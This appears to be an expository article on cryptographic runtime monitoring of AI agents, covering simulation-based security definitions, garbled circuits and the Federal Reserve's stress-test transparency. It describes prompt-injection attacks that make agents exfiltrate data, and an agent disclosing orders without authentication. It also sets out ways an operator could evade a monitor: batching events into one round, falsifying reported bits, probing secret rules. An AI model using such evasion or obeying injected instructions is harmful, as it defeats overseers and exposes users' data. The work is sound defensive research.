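# Cryptographic monitoring of AI systems: the trusted third party as a benchmark, and public or secret specifications

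## What the monitor checks, and what each side wants to hide

Cryptographic monitoring lets an outside party check that a running computer system obeys a rule without seeing what the system produces. The monitored party is called the System, which strictly means the software through which an operator feeds outputs into the protocol. The Monitor applies the rule, called the specification, and at each step learns only whether it has been broken so far. In some versions, the Monitor also keeps the specification secret. In *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025) stated the problem in this form and built a protocol for each version. Karimi's 2026 thesis of the same title explains the work at more length. Their examples are banks, hospitals, self-driving cars and metro trains, not AI agents. Other researchers check AI agents' actions against formal rules,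 but they read those actions unencrypted.

### One run, watched from outside

The checking half of cryptographic monitoring comes from runtime verification, the study of how to observe a system while it runs and raise an alarm when it goes wrong. The two classical ways of verifying software, model checking and theorem proving, happen before deployment and need the source code or a formal model. Model checking explores every state that a model of the program can reach, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. In theorem proving, experts construct a proof that the program meets its specification. A runtime monitor needs neither the source code nor a formal model. It reads the events that the system produces and compares them with the specification as they arrive. Runtime verification gives less coverage, as Karimi notes, because a clean run is evidence only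 about that run.

This trade-off suits an outsider who wants to monitor an AI agent. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), describe a black-box system as one for which no reliable model exists, so observers can learn about it only from its executions. A language model that chooses its own next action is close to a pure example. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) defines the observable behaviour of such an agent as its trace: the sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. (A tool call is the model's request to run a function, such as reading a mailbox or making a payment.) The trace excludes the model's internal reasoning, which the monitor neither reads nor constrains.

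The monitor needs the history because many harmful acts look ordinary in isolation. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. Kekatos and colleagues cite STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that cause harm through a series of individually benign calls and succeed more than 90% of the time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who asked a customer-service agent to return a camera. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first verifying the shopper's identity, even though a second language model was assigned to check its output against the shop's policies. The agent was allowed to look up orders, but only after authentication, so the breach is visible only in the sequence of calls.

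In the cryptographers' model, the System produces an observable output σ[r], a string of s bits, in each round r. The trace is the sequence of these outputs, σ[1], σ[2] and so on. The length of a round depends on the application. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a day for a bank, a month for a hospital and a second for an autopilot. For an agent, one tool call per round is the natural choice.

Someone must also decide which bits describe a tool call, and that choice can matter as much as the rule. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They sorted the calls by keywords and applied five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and on 29.3% of the harmless runs. The second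 figure is far too high for automatic blocking. It was high because the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action sorted as risky. An early version of the sorting also mistook the letters "ack" in the names of unrelated Slack tools for a sign of approval. Correcting this and one similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a cryptographic protocol, the sorting happens on the System's side, where the Monitor cannot inspect it, so whether the reported bits are true is a separate problem.

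### Rules whose breach shows in a finite stretch

These monitors check safety specifications, which forbid some bad event. Bollig defines a safety property as one for which every infinite trace that violates it has a finite prefix u such that, for every continuation v, the trace uv also violates it. Nothing the system does after that prefix can undo the violation. For example, "Never pay an unapproved payee" is a safety property, but "Answer every customer eventually" is not, because the answer may still come after any finite wait.

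Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that mechanisms that only watch a program's steps, and halt it when it is about to break a policy, can enforce only safety properties. Adding a deadline can make a rule enforceable by such mechanisms. They cannot enforce a rule that no user waits forever for a resource, but a ban on waits longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property.

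Schneider's analysis also excludes a guarantee that no private information leaks, which an AI agent's customers would very much like to have. Whether a message carries information about a record depends on what the message would have been if the record had been different, and a monitor of one run cannot check that. It can check a stricter rule that forbids the circumstances in which a leak could happen, but it will then sometimes flag harmless behaviour.

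A verdict of "not broken" also means only that the system has not broken the rule so far. Bollig's monitors return "true", "false" or "?", and for a rule that forbids an event, the answer stays at "?" as long as the system could still break the rule. The single bit in Henzinger and colleagues' protocols is 0 for both "true" and "?", so a 0 doesn't show whether a later breach is possible.

### The specification as a small machine

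To apply a rule about history, a monitor needs a memory. Henzinger and colleagues write the specification as a state machine. Its specification state μ[r] consists of m bits, which hold whatever the rule has to remember from before round r. Two functions do the rest:

- μ[r+1] = nextstate(σ[r], μ[r]) updates the memory.
- flag(σ[r], μ[r]) gives the verdict for the round, which is 1 if the trace so far breaks the specification and 0 otherwise.

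A customer-service agent that reads email from strangers, for example, is vulnerable to prompt injection. As *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains, an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent will read. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from anyone else's, so the agent may follow the attacker's, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. The attack needs untrusted content, access to private data and a channel to the outside. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* therefore allows an agent at most two of these within a session, until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

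The agent in the example always has the strangers' email, so the monitor only needs to track private data and the outside channel. Only one order is dangerous, because a message sent before the agent opened any customer record cannot contain one. The agent therefore emits two bits per round. Bit a is 1 if it read a customer record, and bit e is 1 if it sent a message outside the company. The specification is a two-state machine that forbids sending after an earlier read. This is looser than Meta's rule, since it lets the agent send first and read afterwards. Schneider used the same machine in 2000 to illustrate a ban on sending messages after reading a file, and Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the documentation of a rule language for agent traces, describes an operator for orderings of this kind.

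One bit of memory is enough, with μ = 1 meaning "the agent has read a record". It starts at μ[1] = 0, and the two functions are

nextstate = μ OR a

flag = e AND μ

Here is a run of four rounds:

| Round | a | e | μ before the round | flag | μ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent's output is the same in rounds 1 and 4, so only the memory distinguishes the permitted message from the forbidden one. Because the monitor checks a stand-in for "no leaks", the forbidden message may be innocent. For example, if the agent read an address in round 2 and in round 4 told a courier when to call, the monitor would still flag the message.

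If a = e = 1 in a single round while μ is still 0, the rule leaves the flag at 0 because μ covers only earlier rounds. This cannot happen with one tool call per round, but an operator that reported once an hour could avoid the flag when both events fell within the same hour. The flag can also return to 0 after a breach. In a fifth round without a message, e AND μ would be 0, although by definition the flag should be 1 for any trace that already contains a breach. This does no harm if monitoring stops at the first 1. Otherwise, the specification needs a second state bit to record the breach.

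Cryptographic protocols work on Boolean circuits, so the last step is to compile both functions into one circuit C. Henzinger and colleagues allow a single kind of gate, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and is 1 in every other case. Five of them suffice here:

```
G1 = NAND(μ, μ)      NOT μ
G2 = NAND(a, a)      NOT a
G3 = NAND(e, μ)
G4 = NAND(G1, G2)    μ OR a,  the next state
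G5 = NAND(G3, G3)    e AND μ, the flag
```

Three gates (G1, G2 and G4) make the OR, and two (G3 and G5) make the AND. In round 4, where μ = 1, a = 0 and e = 1, G3 outputs 0, G5 turns that into a flag of 1, and G4 keeps the memory at 1. In the standard notation, the circuit has s = 2 bits of observable output, m = 1 bit of state and c = 5 gates. It has three input wires and two output wires, one of which carries the state into the next round. All the gates are alike, so only the wiring distinguishes this rule from the others that five gates can express on the same inputs.

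### The two parties and their secrets

When the monitored party is an AI agent, the System is the operator's software around the language model. Kamath and colleagues divide an agent into a language model, which turns text into text, a runtime, which finds the tool calls in that text, and a tool runner, which carries them out. The model takes no part in the protocol. The software around it observes each tool call, sets a and e, and does the cryptography. In Karimi's account, the Monitor is typically a regulator, an auditor or a certification body. After some initial setup, the System sends the Monitor one message per round, and the Monitor answers "proceed" or "terminate".

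It would be far easier for the operator to build the specification into its own software and publish the flags, and this is the right design for an operator that only wants a well-behaved agent. Agent-C, a tool by Kamath and colleagues, checks every proposed call against the trace before the call runs. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% on simulated retail and airline customer service. But flags published by the operator give little assurance to someone who doubts the operator. Henzinger and colleagues observe that if hospitals certified themselves, the certificates would lack the impartiality that public confidence requires.

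*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in AI services. People who use someone else's agent have only the developer's word that a guardrail, a filter on the agent's actions or answers, was running. A careless or malicious developer can skip or alter the filter without the user noticing. Jin and colleagues also think it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit, because system prompts and other parts of the implementation are proprietary.

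So the outsider has good reason to check for itself, but the trace it would need contains information the operator has good reason to keep private. The Monitor would learn from the example's two bits alone when the agent opened customer records and how often it wrote to people outside. A realistic σ[r] would hold payees, order numbers or amounts. Trade secrets can leak in the same way. Koll, Hang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring in the Dark* that drones reporting their positions, speeds and battery charges to a traffic authority reveal much about their operator's business. The specification state needs protection too. In round 3 of the example no rule is broken, yet a Monitor that could read μ[3] = 1 would know that the agent had already opened a record. Henzinger and colleagues' protocols therefore hide the state as well as the outputs.

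The Monitor wants to hide the specification itself, partly because an operator who knows the exact rule may find ways to evade it. Koll and colleagues add a commercial motive from chip testing, where design companies send their work to outside testers. A testing company refines its specifications over years of experience with different designs, and they are a large part of what it sells. Secrecy also hides which outputs the Monitor looks at, which an operator could learn from the circuit. This reveals almost nothing when there are only two output bits, but it reveals a lot when there are thousands of outputs and the rule is small.

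If both sides completely trusted a third party, they could give it their secrets and let it announce the verdicts. The protocols are meant to work as well without one. The operator's outputs stay hidden in every version. The specification can be public, so that both sides know the rule, or secret, so that only the Monitor knows it. A secret specification can also be required to pass a check against published limits.

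## The trusted third party as benchmark: what correct and secure monitoring mean

Cryptographers use a hypothetical trusted third party as a benchmark. They describe what each side would learn if this honest outsider did the checking, and they call a real protocol secure if neither side learns more from it than that. They need this comparison because the verdict itself gives the Monitor some information about the System's outputs, so "secure" cannot mean that the Monitor learns nothing about them.

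### Where the method comes from

The same difficulty arises with ordinary encryption. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted message may already know that it is in English, so no scheme could guarantee that they know nothing about the message. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, explains how to solve this by comparing the eavesdropper with a stand-in who has the same background knowledge but never sees the ciphertext. If the stand-in can work out as much about the message, the ciphertext revealed nothing.

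To show that such a stand-in exists, cryptographers build it from the eavesdropper's algorithm. The stand-in encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs the eavesdropper's algorithm on the result and outputs its answer. If no efficient algorithm can tell an encryption of zeros from an encryption of the message, the eavesdropper's algorithm must do about as well on either. The stand-in is called a "simulator" because it simulates what the eavesdropper would have seen. It must be given the length of the message, because the ciphertext does not hide that.

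Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff extended simulation to conversations between two parties in the mid-1980s, when they defined the zero-knowledge proof. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) explains that the prover in such a proof gives highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true but "not a single additional bit of information about the proof". In Lindell's version of the definition, a simulator given only the statement of the theorem must be able to generate everything the verifier sees. The verifier learns nothing from the conversation except that the theorem is true, because the verifier could have generated the same conversation without the prover.

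A verifier in a zero-knowledge proof has no secrets, whereas both sides of a monitoring protocol do. The closer ancestor is therefore a 1987 paper. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Play Any Mental Game*, considered players who each hold a secret input and want to compute some function of all of them. This is easy with "an extra, trusted party". Each player hands over an input, and the trusted party runs the computation in private and announces the result. The players' task is to achieve the same without the extra party. All of them must end up with the same output, and it must be the correct one. Privacy means that whatever some of the players can compute after the protocol, they could also have computed from their own inputs and the announced result. Goldreich and colleagues proved that such a protocol exists for any efficient computation if every player follows the instructions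 and trapdoor functions exist. (A trapdoor function is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key.)

Privacy in this sense allows whatever the result itself reveals, so it can be very weak. If three people add up their salaries, each learns only the total of the other two. If two people do it, each can subtract their own salary to find the other's, and the protocol still counts as private because the trusted party's announcement would have revealed just as much. Goldreich and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which the function outputs all the inputs and every protocol is private. Monitoring has the same weakness. If the flag were a copy of one bit of σ[r], the Monitor would read that bit in every round, through a protocol that met every definition in this field. An operator that did not know the specification could not tell that this was happening.

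### The two ideal settings

Henzinger and colleagues adapt the trusted party to a check that repeats and has a memory. They write τ[r] for the flag in round r. With an open specification, both sides already know the circuit C, and the imagined run goes as follows:

1. Before the first round, the Monitor gives the third party the initial specification state μ[1].
2. In round r, the System gives the third party its observable output σ[r].
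3. The third party computes τ[r] = flag(σ[r], μ[r]) and sends this one bit to the Monitor.
4. The third party computes μ[r+1] = nextstate(σ[r], μ[r]), stores it for the next round and shows it to nobody.

The System receives nothing. The Monitor knows μ[1], because it chose it, but neither side sees any later state.

When the specification is hidden, only the first step changes. The Monitor gives the third party C as well as μ[1], and the third party applies a circuit that the System has never seen.

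Even when the specification is public, the Monitor hands over the initial state in private because it can contain a secret. For example, a public rule might forbid payments above a limit that is stored in the specification state. The operator then knows that a limit exists but not how high it is. The customer-service agent from the earlier example has no such secret, because anyone who read the circuit would guess that its one-bit memory starts at 0.

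The third party is honest, but it has no independent knowledge of the System. If the operator's software reports a = 0 after the agent has read a customer record, the third party will accept it as true. Because the definitions use this third party as the benchmark, they do not count a false report as a failure of the protocol.

### Semi-honest parties and what they see

In a real protocol, the System and the Monitor each run a program, without a third party. They first exchange some material in a setup phase, which Henzinger and colleagues count as round 0.

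The definitions assume that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that each follows its program exactly but tries to learn more from what it has seen. Goldreich and colleagues introduced this as "a new notion" and called it a passive adversary. Their example is a voter who respects the majority's decision, and so does not corrupt the count, but wants to know who voted for whom. *How to Play any Mental Game*, Goldreich's (2003) short summary of the same paper, uses the word "semi-honest".

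Lindell calls this a very weak model of an adversary. It doesn't cover even a party that only chooses its random bits in a non-random way, and such a party may be able to break the protocol completely. A protocol that is secure in this model does guarantee that nothing leaks by accident, which can be enough for parties that largely trust each other. Karimi thinks the model suits a regulator and a service provider, since both have institutional reasons to follow the protocol.

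Lindell also points out that some problems become trivial if the parties are assumed to be semi-honest. In a zero-knowledge proof, for example, the prover can just say that the statement is true, because it is assumed to be honest. Similarly, if the circuit and the initial state are both public, a semi-honest System can compute every flag itself and send it to the Monitor. This arrangement is correct and secure without any cryptography, because the Monitor gets the right answers and learns nothing else. But the System is then certifying itself, which an outsider has good reason to distrust. If the specification is completely public, the case for an encrypted check therefore has to rest on doubts about the operator that the semi-honest model leaves out. If the Monitor has a secret in C or μ[1], the arrangement fails, because the System would need that secret to compute the flag.

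A party's view consists of its input, the random bits it used and the messages it received during a run. A simulator is an efficient algorithm designed to imitate that view using only what the party would have had in the ideal setting, which is its input and whatever the third party sent it. If the imitation is convincing enough, the party could have produced it alone, so it cannot have learned anything more from the real messages.

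The standards for correctness and security depend on the security parameter n, which both sides agree on beforehand and which sets the length of the keys. All parties, simulators and attackers must run in time polynomial in n. A function ε(n) is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ is not.

Real and fake views are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. Lindell's formal version compares two families of random strings, X(a, n) and Y(a, n), where a stands for the parties' inputs. For every efficient algorithm D there must be a negligible ε such that, for all a and n,

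|Pr[D(X(a, n)) = 1] − Pr[D(Y(a, n)) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

Goldreich and colleagues describe D as a judge who receives one sample and has to guess which family it came from. The guess must be almost independent of the true answer. The test is demanding because the judge may know a, which consists of both parties' secrets. Even a judge who already has the System's trace must be unable to tell the Monitor's real view from a fake that the simulator made without the trace.

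### Correctness

A monitoring protocol is correct if the Monitor almost always ends up with the flags that the third party would have sent. In symbols, for every circuit C, initial state μ[1] and sequence of outputs σ[1], …, σ[ℓ],

Pr[the Monitor outputs τ[1], …, τ[ℓ]] ≥ 1 − 1/nᵈ for every fixed d.

This is meant in Lindell's sense, in which the bound for each d has to hold only once n is large enough, so the chance of error is negligible. If the bounds for every d had to hold at a single value of n, the definition would require certainty, because raising d makes 1/nᵈ as small as one likes.

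The protocols can still err because they use random keys, and a wrong key might happen to produce something that looks like a valid result. For the open-specification protocol, Karimi bounds the probability of any such accident in ℓ rounds by c · ℓ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰, where c is the number of gates. With the example's five gates and four rounds, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹.

Henzinger and colleagues define correctness and privacy separately, which is not always safe. Micali and Rogaway (1991) complained that secure computation had so far "resisted a full and satisfactory formulation", and they proposed one in which a special kind of simulator ties the two requirements together. Lindell gives an example of a fault that separate definitions can miss. Two parties pool their lists of data, and each should receive its own independent random sample from the pool. A faulty protocol gives both of them the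 same sample. Each party's view is easy to simulate because it contains a random sample, but each party now knows exactly what the other received. To detect the fault, one must examine a party's view together with the other party's output.

This cannot happen in monitoring, because nextstate and flag involve no randomness, so C, μ[1] and σ determine every flag. A judge who knows these inputs can compute the flags, and showing the flags alongside the view would therefore not make the judge's task easier.

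The separation also depends on the parties being semi-honest. A semi-honest party uses its real input, so there is a single right answer to compare the output with. But a malicious party can substitute a different input, and the right answer then depends on the input it chose.

### Security with an open and with a hidden specification

Suppose first that both sides know C. A protocol is secure without specification hiding if there are two efficient simulators, Sim_Mon and Sim_Sys, such that for every initial state μ[1], every sequence σ and every n,

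```
Sim_Mon(C, μ[1], τ[1], …, τ[ℓ])  ≈  view_Mon
Sim_Sys(C, σ[1], …, σ[ℓ])        ≈  view_Sys
```

where ≈ means "computationally indistinguishable", and both simulators also know n. In words, whatever the Monitor sees could have been made up from the specification and the flags, and whatever the System sees could have been made up from the specification and its own outputs. The Monitor therefore learns nothing about σ beyond what the flags imply, and the System learns nothing about μ[1] or any later state. (Henzinger and colleagues' notation lists both μ[1] and σ after the name of each simulator, because the comparison ranges over both. Neither simulator receives the other side's secret.)

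With specification hiding, the System's simulator loses C and has to manage with the number of gates, c:

```
Sim_Mon(C, μ[1], τ[1], …, τ[ℓ])  ≈  view_Mon
Sim_Sys(c, σ[1], …, σ[ℓ])        ≈  view_Sys
```

These comparisons must hold for every circuit C as well as for every μ[1], σ and n. Karimi's reason is that the protocol must protect every specification equally well, but there is also a more technical one. When the specification is open, the definition concerns one fixed circuit, so the simulators can safely be designed for that circuit. When the specification is hidden, allowing this would make the definition accept insecure protocols. Suppose the Monitor sends C to the System. For any particular C, a simulator with that circuit written into its code can fake the message perfectly. The protocol fails the definition only if a single simulator has to work for all circuits, because that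 simulator would have to guess which one the Monitor holds.

The negligible function must not depend on the circuit either. Lindell shows that some definitions become worthless if each input may have its own negligible function. For example, a monitoring protocol might hide small circuits but send any circuit with more than log₂ n gates in the clear. Any fixed circuit is hidden once n is large enough, so this protocol would satisfy a definition that allowed a separate negligible function for each circuit. Yet at n = 1024, which Karimi treats as the minimum for industrial use, it would expose every specification with more than ten gates.

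### Circuit size as a permitted leak

The number of gates, c, is best treated as public from the outset, like the length of an encrypted message. The System prepares the encrypted gates in the hidden-specification protocol, so both sides must agree on c before it starts. Without this assumption, the definition, read strictly, would require a protocol to hide c, because the third party in the ideal setting never tells the System its value. Similarly, in the ideal world that Koll and colleagues use for their own monitoring protocol, both parties know a maximum input length, and the third party rejects anything longer.

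In practice the System also learns m, the number of bits in the specification state. During setup, the System offers the Monitor two keys for each bit of μ[1], and the Monitor takes one by oblivious transfer, which hides its choice from the System. The System can count these transfers, so its simulator needs m as well as c.

The operator would learn little from these numbers about a small rule on a small system. In the agent example, where s = 2, m = 1 and c = 5, there are about 4.7 million ways to wire the gates if each gate can take its inputs from the three input wires and from earlier gates that are not outputs. Many of these wirings compute the same thing, but the operator would still have many candidates.

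The circuit's size reveals more when the System has thousands of output bits. Five gates have ten inputs in total, so the operator would know that the rule depends on at most ten of those bits. To hide this, the Monitor can pad the circuit with gates that don't affect the result, so that the operator learns only an upper limit on the size of the unpadded circuit. Padding adds a moderate amount of computation and communication, since Karimi finds that computing time and message size grow in proportion to c + s + m. Koll and colleagues get a similar effect with a single circuit that accepts any formula up to a given depth.

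### The agent example

The agent in the earlier example may not send a message outside the company (e = 1) after reading a customer record (a = 1). For its run of four rounds, with each output written as (a, e) and the specification hidden, the two simulators have the following tasks:

| Simulator for | What it receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| the Monitor | C, μ[1] = 0 and the flags 0, 0, 0, 1 | the Monitor's random bits, the System's setup messages, and four round messages that yield the flags 0, 0, 0, 1 |
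| the System | the outputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1), with c = 5 and m = 1 | the System's random bits and the Monitor's setup messages |

The Monitor's simulator is harder to build than the System's. A judge can run the Monitor's program on the fake messages and check the output, so the messages must produce the right flags even though the simulator is not given the agent's actions. Karimi's simulator does this with fake encrypted gates that give the same result for every input. The System receives no flags in the ideal setting, so its simulator has no results to match.

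Suppose a second agent does nothing in round 2 and reads the record in round 3 instead. Its outputs are (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its flags are again 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Monitor's simulator receives the same information about both agents, so it produces the same distribution of fakes. The Monitor's real view of each agent is indistinguishable from those fakes, so the two real views are indistinguishable from each other. The Monitor therefore cannot tell from the messages whether the agent read the record in round 2 or in round 3.

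The Monitor can still draw conclusions from the flags, and the trusted third party would not have prevented that. The last flag is 1 only if the agent sent an outside message in round 4 and had read a record before. With one tool call per round, each round contains a read, an outside message or neither, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible traces of four rounds. Only 12 of them give the flags 0, 0, 0, 1, four for each possible round of the first read (1, 2 or 3). The Monitor thus learns that the agent first read a record in one of these three rounds and sent nothing outside between that read and round 4. If all 81 traces seemed equally likely beforehand, the first read is equally likely to have been in any of the three rounds.

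Karimi stresses that the ideal world is "not a world of zero leakage". Both parties can also count the rounds. How much a Monitor can infer from the flags over a long run is a separate question, and no protocol that delivers the flags can leak less than the ideal setting does.

### Whether the System learns the verdict

The protocol does not match the ideal setting, in which, as Karimi puts it, "The System never sees the verdict". In the protocol, the Monitor answers each round with "proceed" or "terminate", and "terminate" means that the flag was 1. The System receives this answer, so it is part of the System's view and the simulator has to reproduce it.

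For a hidden specification, this is impossible. Take a second rule that forbids the agent to read a record after sending a message outside the company. Its circuit is the old one with a and e exchanged, so it also has five gates and one bit of state. On the example's trace, the old rule raises its first flag in round 4, and the new one raises it in round 2, when the agent reads a record after its first message. The System's simulator receives the same four outputs and the same c and m in both cases, so its input does not determine whether it should write "terminate" after round 2 or round 4. However large n is, a judge will catch it about half the time under either rule if it chooses at random, and any other strategy does worse under one of them.

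An open specification has the same problem if μ[1] is secret. Suppose the Monitor starts the agent's rule at μ[1] = 1, perhaps because the agent read a record in an earlier session. The message in round 1 then triggers an immediate "terminate", which reveals the initial state to the operator. The answer is harmless only when both C and μ[1] are public, because the System can then compute the flags from its own outputs.

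The preprint by Henzinger and colleagues mentions the "proceed" and "terminate" answers in its proofs but leaves them out of the view that the simulator has to imitate. The published version makes the answer optional. Karimi's thesis includes the answers in the System's view and gives the flags to its simulator, describing them as among "the outputs it is entitled to receive". However, the System is not entitled to them in the thesis's ideal setting.

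Either of two changes would repair this with little alteration to the proofs. The first is to let the third party send the flag to both sides. Goldreich and colleagues' trusted party announces its result to everyone, and both parties also learn the outcome in Koll and colleagues' ideal world. With this change, the simulator in Karimi's thesis receives exactly what it should. However, the promise to the Monitor becomes weaker, because the System may now learn c, m and whatever its own flags imply about the specification. The flags can reveal up to one bit per round about a rule that the Monitor wanted to keep secret, and an operator could vary its outputs to see which ones the Monitor objects to. The definition would also have to allow for this, because it currently treats σ as a fixed sequence, whereas an operator that receives flags can choose each output based on the earlier flags.

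The other repair is to withhold the answer from the System. The protocol runs just as well without it, because the System does not need the flag to prepare its next message. Henzinger and colleagues count one-way communication as an advantage where the hardware for two-way communication is missing. With the answer withheld, the ideal setting needs no change, and the view in the preprint is complete.

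But a Monitor that never answers cannot use the protocol to stop an agent and has to act some other way. If it has the agent shut down immediately after round 4, the operator learns that the round was flagged. The protocol would still meet the definition, because the shutdown is not one of its messages. If the operator knows that a breach always brings a prompt shutdown, it can also infer from the absence of one that there was no breach. Withholding the answer therefore protects the specification only if the Monitor can wait before acting. An auditor who reports once a quarter, for example, reveals whether the agent broke the rule in that quarter, but not in which round.

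The better choice therefore depends on what the monitoring is for. If the agent can make payments or delete files, the Monitor will usually want to stop it at the first breach, so the ideal setting should also give the flag to the System. For a periodic audit, the Monitor can keep the flags to itself until the report is due.

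## The case for a public specification, and the protocol that serves it

If both the specification and its initial state are public, the Monitor can answer "terminate" without revealing anything secret. This is convenient for the cryptographer, but the main reasons to publish a specification concern the people who have to work under it.

Operators can obey a rule only if they know it. An operator that knows its agent must not write to outsiders after opening a customer record can block that sequence of calls, or have a staff member send the message. If the rule is secret, the operator first learns of it when the Monitor stops the agent, may not know which action was at fault, and cannot contest the decision. An operator that has seen the rule can point out that a flagged message, such as the earlier one to the courier, leaked nothing, and ask for an exception. Outsiders who read a public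 circuit can also find mistakes that favour the operator, such as the gap that lets an hourly report hide a read and a message in the same round.

Henzinger and colleagues point out that publishing the circuit also shows the operator which of the System's inputs, outputs and internal states the specification examines. The operator can trace the circuit to confirm that a sensitive bit doesn't affect the flag, and can then leave that bit out of σ[r], because the protocol doesn't need data that the rule ignores. The operator can also refuse a rule whose flag copies a private bit.

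Cryptographers generally distrust secret designs, because designs leak and are hard to replace. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured everything about it except the key. A secret specification has the same weakness as a secret design if its value depends on the operator's ignorance, since a single employee could leak it. Strictly speaking, Kerckhoffs's principle does not forbid secret specifications, because the protocol that hides the specification is public and the specification serves as the key. But it makes a poor key, because a good key is random and quick to replace. A rule about customer records, for example, is easy to guess, and any replacement would have to forbid much the same conduct.

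However, a public rule is easier to game, and a testing company that sells its specifications cannot make them public. Karimi therefore reserves the open setting for rules that are public anyway, such as a regulatory standard.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The US Federal Reserve recently had to choose whether to publish a rule of this kind or keep it secret. Each year it estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The estimate helps set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital the bank must hold. The purpose is to ensure that large banks can keep lending to households and businesses even in a severe recession (Federal Reserve, 2025). The banks knew the scenario in advance, but the Fed kept secret the full models it used to turn a scenario into losses. Banks give the Fed their data unencrypted, so this example is relevant to whether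 the rule should be secret, but not to how to keep the trace private.

The biggest banks had wanted for years to see the models. Some Fed governors agreed with them, including Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021 (Hintze, 2026). In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the tests, and industry groups sued it that month, complaining that opaque models produced volatile results. Michelle Bowman, the present vice chair for supervision, later regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

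In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing its supervisory stress test models for the first time. The documentation covered the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them. Bowman expected publication to make the tests fairer and more effective and to strengthen market discipline. Critics cited in GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* feared it would invite gamesmanship.

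Publication soon led to corrections. By 1 December 2025 the Fed had revised its documentation of the models for pre-provision net revenue, which is a bank's income before it sets money aside for bad loans. It also released a comparison of the 2025 results under the old and proposed models (Federal Reserve, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As*, 2025). In September 2026 Bowman said that two provisions of the final framework had come from public comments (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, 2026). This supports the claim that outsiders can correct a rule once they can read it, although a change made in response to comments need not be an improvement. Many of those with the strongest reasons to comment work for the banks, which would benefit from an easier test as well as a more accurate one.

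The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is Bao Yilong's (2026) *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed will now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. It chose that date so that every result in the average comes from models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the changes to halve the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements without materially altering their overall level.

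Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reform, warned that it would considerably weaken the tests and, with them, the banks' resilience. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association replied, in effect, that openness makes the tests more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more prudently. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, objected for a different reason. He thinks the tests are increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop using them to set capital requirements and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. His proposal separates two jobs that the tests had combined. A bank has a strong claim to see the formula that sets its capital requirement, but a much weaker claim to know in advance every question a supervisor may ask.

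The results don't yet show whether Barr is right. In June 2026 the banks' aggregate capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the regime in 2020 (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026). But the scenario changes each year, so a small fall doesn't show that banks had learned to exploit the models. *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) also reports that the Board decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, so a good result in 2026 could not lower any bank's requirement.

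### Encrypting one gate

A public specification also allows simpler cryptography. Henzinger and colleagues adapt the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. It is an encrypted circuit that its receiver can evaluate without seeing the values inside. The System encrypts every gate of the specification and sends the result to the Monitor, which evaluates it.

Take gate G3 of the agent's specification, which computes NAND(e, μ) from the outside-message bit e and the state bit μ. For each of the gate's three wires, the System draws two random strings, called labels, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Write them as E⁰ and E¹ for the wire e, M⁰ and M¹ for the wire μ, and N⁰ and N¹ for the output. The System then makes one ciphertext for each row of the gate's truth table:

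```
e = 0, μ = 0:   Enc(E⁰, M⁰; N¹)
e = 0, μ = 1:   Enc(E⁰, M¹; N¹)
e = 1, μ = 0:   Enc(E¹, M⁰; N¹)
e = 1, μ = 1:   Enc(E¹, M¹; N⁰)
```

Here Enc(K, K′; X) is an encryption of X that only someone with both keys, K and K′, can decrypt. The labels of the input wires serve as the keys, and the label of the output wire is X.

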